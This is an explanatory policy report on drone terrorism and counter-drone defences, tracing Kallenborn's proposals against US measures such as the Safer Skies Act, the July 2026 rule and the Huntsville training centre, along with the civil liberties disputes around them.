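Ukraine may have done the same two years earlier. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report of 10 June 2026 in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and calls it, "if confirmed", the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against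 people in combat. The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had wreckage to examine, although Kramer also reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems.

Software that is ordered to destroy anything in an area needs almost no ability to distinguish between targets. Such an attack is close to the opposite of mass discriminatory terrorism, and much easier to carry out.

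### Have terrorists used it?

No public evidence shows that a terrorist group has used a drone that selected its own target. Houthi drones that follow preset routes navigate automatically but do not select their targets. In 2025, *On the Horizon* treated AI targeting as something terrorists might adopt later.

Warnings published since then have not identified an attack in which software picked the target. Early in 2026 the United Nations reported that the Islamic State and its affiliates were using drones more effectively, which they could do with human pilots. In September, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) previewed a briefing on militants' use of artificial intelligence, drones and encrypted platforms for "recruitment and attack planning", but a group could use a chatbot to write propaganda and still fly its drones by hand. The same month, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats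 from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that analysts considered the jihadi movement too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but thought new technology posed an equally dangerous threat. DeBree said in November that drone technology was spreading "very quickly" to cartels and domestic terrorists.

The Russian and Ukrainian cases show that the technology works well enough to kill and that some of the hardware is sold to the public. They also show that it takes a lot of practice. DroneXL reports that Russia began test flights of this model in May 2026, after months of trials on another drone, and the weapon still flew into a wall in July.

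It might be hard to recognise that a terrorist attack was autonomous. Kallenborn warned in 2020 that full autonomy would be difficult to verify because it exists mainly in code. A forensic team in Zaporizhzhia had wreckage from several attacks and software that anyone could read, but investigators at a burned army post in the Sahel may have neither.

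## What defences did he propose, and what has been adopted?

Kallenborn's most detailed defensive proposal, *Build a National Counter-Drone Network* (Defense One, July 2020), starts from the closure of Gatwick airport, near London, in December 2018. By his account, two drones entered the airport's airspace from different directions. The authorities couldn't tell whether the drones were hostile or armed, or whether more were coming, so they grounded flights for 30 hours, although nobody attacked the airport. The culprits were still at large when he wrote.

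He doubted that the United States would do better. A defender has to detect the drone, judge its intent, choose a response and launch something that can stop it. A drone flying at 100 mph covers five miles in three minutes. The owner of a private site would spend those minutes calling for help, because only certain federal bodies could legally operate counter-drone systems.

Several laws restricted defences against drones. Federal law treated interference with a drone like interference with a crewed aircraft. Kallenborn and colleagues added in *Swarming Terror* that jammers can block legitimate signals along with hostile ones. Even tracking a drone could be illegal, because police who intercept its signals may violate wiretapping law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 2018 Congress exempted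 the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from these laws for specified protective work, but not city police forces or refinery owners.

### Defensive drones with distant pilots

Kallenborn proposed a defence that would work within the law. The government would station defensive drones at airports, on the border, on container cranes and on the White House lawn. Federal officers would fly them from one or more central facilities, so the pilots would already have legal authority and the aircraft would already be on site. Some drones would stop an intruding drone while others looked for whoever had launched it. Officials could move drones from a nuclear plant to a refinery if intelligence pointed to a threat there, and the drones could also show police where the attackers were during an ordinary ground attack.

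He expected the network to be cheap to staff, and wrote that one operator could plausibly run the whole system if the country suffered one drone attack a year. That estimate is based on the number of attacks, but the operator's workload would depend on the number of alarms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded 601 drone sightings near American airports between April and June 2026, according to Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* That is more than six a day, and it doesn't include sightings at other sites, such as stadiums and power stations.

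Many alarms are false. After residents of New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that officials attributed the sightings to lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. An attack on several sites at once would add to the operators' workload. Kallenborn proposed adding defensive drones as attackers used more drones, but that would require more operators or more automation.

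He was more cautious about communications, writing that the government would need regional or local centres instead of a national one if control signals were fast enough only over a few miles. He also wanted Homeland Security to merge its counter-drone offices into one organisation.

### Buyers, sellers and builders

*Swarming Terror* also looked for ways to detect a plot before an attack. Its warning signs include mass purchases of drones, interest in software for managing several at once, and experiments with drones in general. Since sellers see the orders first, Kallenborn and colleagues wanted officials to teach manufacturers and distributors when to report a customer.

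Reports from drone sellers would help most against large attacks, which few groups can mount. An order for 50 drones should attract attention, but the attackers in Barten and Tin's data never used more than five, and an order for two looks like a hobbyist's in a country with over a million registered drones.

Writing in HSToday, Kallenborn and Sullivan recommended closer relations with drone manufacturers, which already used measures such as identity checks and geofencing (software limits on where a drone can fly). They thought such measures would reduce the threat but probably not eliminate it, and would give investigators useful information after an incident. But DJI, a Chinese company with about 70% of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace hard geofencing with warnings that pilots can ignore, as Paterson and Khalil report. A month later, American regulators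 moved to ban sales of its new products, which makes it harder for officials to work closely with the company.

These measures do little about a group that builds its own drones, because it need not install geofencing or show identification to buy a finished aircraft. A group that modifies a commercial drone may be able to disable the restrictions. Paterson and Khalil cite a doctoral student in Britain whom police arrested in 2023 for 3D-printing drones for the Islamic State. Sellers watching for bulk orders would miss such a person, although test flights or an interest in control software might still reveal a builder. Paterson and Khalil suggest a shared database of prohibited designs that printing companies could block, but they concede that many printed drone parts have legitimate uses.

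Remote identification has a similar gap. The FAA requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) point out that operators with criminal intent are the least likely to comply. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* accepts this but argues that identification helps police separate compliant pilots from those who deserve a closer look. That would reduce the number of alarms even if no terrorist ever broadcast an identity.

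In his 2021 essay on swarms, Kallenborn proposed a change to the United Nations register of conventional arms, to which governments report arms transfers. He wanted it to include a category for unmanned systems, with a sub-category for drones capable of swarming, so that other countries could monitor their spread. Of his proposals, this one would have the least effect on terrorists who build their own weapons. It might reveal which states were acquiring swarms, and so which could pass them to groups they sponsor, but it would not record drones or parts that a cell bought online. A count of states' aircraft would also miss any swarming software added later.

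### Protecting the site and treating the wounded

Defences at the target can work no matter who built the drone. Kallenborn and Sullivan argued in HSToday that each site needs defences suited to its own weaknesses. Bollards may be enough for a federal building, but a chemical plant might have little protection against a group of drones that navigate by terrain. The federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants had lapsed when they wrote.

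They also wanted planners to compare drones with other means of attack, because "novel does not mean better". A plant that buys drone detectors but leaves its gate open to trucks has probably spent its money on the lesser danger. The comparison matters because nobody can equip every site with counter-drone systems. Paterson and Khalil note that each system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, and that no single type works against every kind of drone.

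Some attacks will succeed despite these defences, and Kallenborn has worked on medical preparation for them with Derrick Tin and Gregory Ciottone, two specialists in disaster medicine. In *Rise of the Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Tin, Kallenborn and colleagues (2021) urged doctors who prepare for terrorism to consider how drones could alter mass-casualty attacks or create new kinds. Most drone attacks so far have injured too few people to strain a well-equipped hospital, so the case for special preparation depends on the rare large attack.

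In *Send in the Robots*, Kallenborn, Tin and Ciottone (2023) described how rescuers could use drones. Aerial drones could search for survivors and help medics decide whom to treat first. Ground vehicles, some able to carry over 1,000 kg, could bring in supplies and take out casualties, and others could clean up after a chemical attack. The main attraction is that a robot can enter a collapsing building in place of a firefighter. They admitted that some of these ideas were fanciful. They wanted funders to pay for research to "separate hype from reality", and they wanted emergency agencies, local hospitals and other organisations to run pilot programmes.

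This proposal depends less on Kallenborn's forecasts about terrorism than his others do, because the same machines would be useful after an earthquake. But they would add friendly aircraft to a sky that police may be trying to clear. The Atlantic Council describes a case near the Mexican border in which the US military shot down a threatening drone with a laser, then learned that it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection.

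### Firing above a crowd

Kallenborn and Sullivan wrote in HSToday that police endanger a crowd if they fire at a drone above it, but also if they let an armed drone continue. They offered no rule for choosing, and drones that resist jamming would force the choice more often.

Under a federal rule issued in July 2026, local officers must conclude from all the circumstances that a threat is credible before they act, and their response must be proportionate, according to the Congressional Research Service. A court can use this standard to judge the decision afterwards, but it doesn't help an officer identify whether the object under a drone is a camera or a bomb.

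The rule also depends on police knowing in advance what they will be protecting. A senior official must sign a plan for each operation to stop drones, and the agency must notify the FBI's training centre beforehand. Prisons and infrastructure sites can have standing plans that last up to a year. These arrangements suit a scheduled event, such as a football final, much better than a surprise attack on a street market.

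### What Washington adopted

American policy began to change before that rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the first national action plan, released that April, listed eight recommendations. They included a pilot programme that would let selected local police forces stop drones, a list of approved detection equipment, a national training centre, a database of drone incidents and a comprehensive criminal statute. *Swarming Terror* cites the plan and came out two months after it, so the paper cannot have inspired the plan.

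Much of the plan has become policy, in some cases in a stronger form. President Donald Trump signed the Safer Skies Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Counter-Drone Powers Expand After Trump Signs Defense Bill* (2025) reported. The Act lets any state, local, tribal or territorial police or prison agency that meets the training and other requirements detect, track and stop threatening drones, rather than limiting these powers to a pilot for a few forces. The July 2026 rule, which is still interim, put the Act into effect and limits agencies to approved equipment. The agencies' authority lapses at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it.

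Existing reporting rules are a narrower counterpart to the proposed database. Local agencies must report within 48 hours when they stop or confiscate a drone, and must summarise all their counter-drone operations twice a year. These reports should provide a good record of what police do, but they will miss drones that no agency tried to track or stop.

The training centre opened in Huntsville, Alabama, in November 2025 and quickly became a bottleneck. Officers can qualify online to detect drones, but they usually need a two-week residential course to qualify to stop them. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, with priority for World Cup host cities. Walsh (2026) reports in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* that 29 governors asked in October for more places and regional courses. The rule allows the attorney general to approve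 other training sites, and Crenshaw and Roberti want the final version to require additional sites.

Policy departs most clearly from Kallenborn's network in who operates the defences. He wanted a few federal operators to cover many sites remotely, whereas Congress gave authority to local officers who could be at the scene. His plan would have needed far fewer trained people, which looks attractive given that the total is 61. But it would also have required aircraft, maintenance and fast data links at every protected site, and he had left open whether the links would work. Local officers can also look for the pilot themselves.

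Kallenborn wanted a single counter-drone organisation inside Homeland Security. The Pentagon has a partial equivalent, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates policy, purchasing and training across the government. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reported that five departments agreed on 9 November 2026 on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone technology.

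The documented influence on these measures came from people other than Kallenborn. Wakefield, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Drones and National Security*, attribute the Safer Skies Act largely to more than 30 governors who wrote to congressional leaders in September 2025. The airport executives' association, AAAE, in its alert *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, points to the White House, which pushed for the local powers after both chambers had left them out of their original bills. Both accounts may be right, and neither mentions Kallenborn. His HSToday biography says he has influenced state, federal and global security policies but doesn't name any.

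Private owners, whose difficulties helped motivate the network, still have to wait for someone else to stop a threatening drone. U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) would let owners of high-risk sites, or their guards and contractors, stop such drones themselves after federal certification. The sites would include at least nuclear power stations and the most important parts of the electricity grid. The bill authorises $250 million in grants and would shield operators from lawsuits except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cotton introduced it on 22 April 2026, and a companion bill followed in the House on 9 June. Both went to committee, with no further action on the public record. The bill would solve the delay Kallenborn identified by giving companies a power that his network reserved for the federal government.

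### Aircraft, phones and the Constitution

Aviation officials have reason to worry when thousands more people may one day be allowed to disable drones in flight. In a statement published by Unmanned Airspace, Representative Rick Larsen complained that the Safer Skies Act minimised the FAA's role and expanded risky technology with "lax safety guardrails". As an example of what can go wrong even among federal agencies, the Atlantic Council cites a case in which Customs and Border Protection fired a laser at a suspected cartel drone with the Pentagon's approval, and the FAA halted flights at El Paso.

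The government has responded by trying to improve coordination. Local agencies must notify the FAA within five minutes of activating counter-drone equipment. Under the November agreement, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can close airspace if it thinks the systems need further precautions. Neither measure had much of a track record by December 2026.

The difficulty with jamming also remains. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, asked the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider four of its counter-drone actions. It argues that the actions conflict with the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

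Civil liberties objections are broader. At a Senate hearing in 2025, before Congress extended the powers to local police, one witness argued that even the federal authority was unconstitutional because it allowed agencies to intercept signals and destroy drones without a warrant or a clear link to a threat. In *Counter-Drone Laws Under Fire*, the lawyer Dawn Zoldi replied that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a drone's location because drones nearly always fly in public. A federal appeals court had used the same reasoning to uphold remote identification. Zoldi also argued that police may seize a drone without a warrant in an emergency, as long as the owner can challenge the loss afterwards.

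The privacy argument is strong for a sensor that records only a drone's location, but weaker for equipment that captures what the drone's operator sends or receives. The law is unclear even about simple sensors. Crenshaw and Roberti complain that the July rule leaves companies unsure whether they may use radio detectors, while an FAA proposal would require sites that want flight restrictions to monitor drones' identification broadcasts.

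Zoldi also replied that the powers were "tightly held" because the attorney general or the homeland security secretary had to approve their use. The Safer Skies Act has weakened that reply, because a local agency's own official can now sign the plan. The July rule forbids using the powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights, such as protesters or journalists filming a march, but an agency may still be able to do so if it can cite a second reason.
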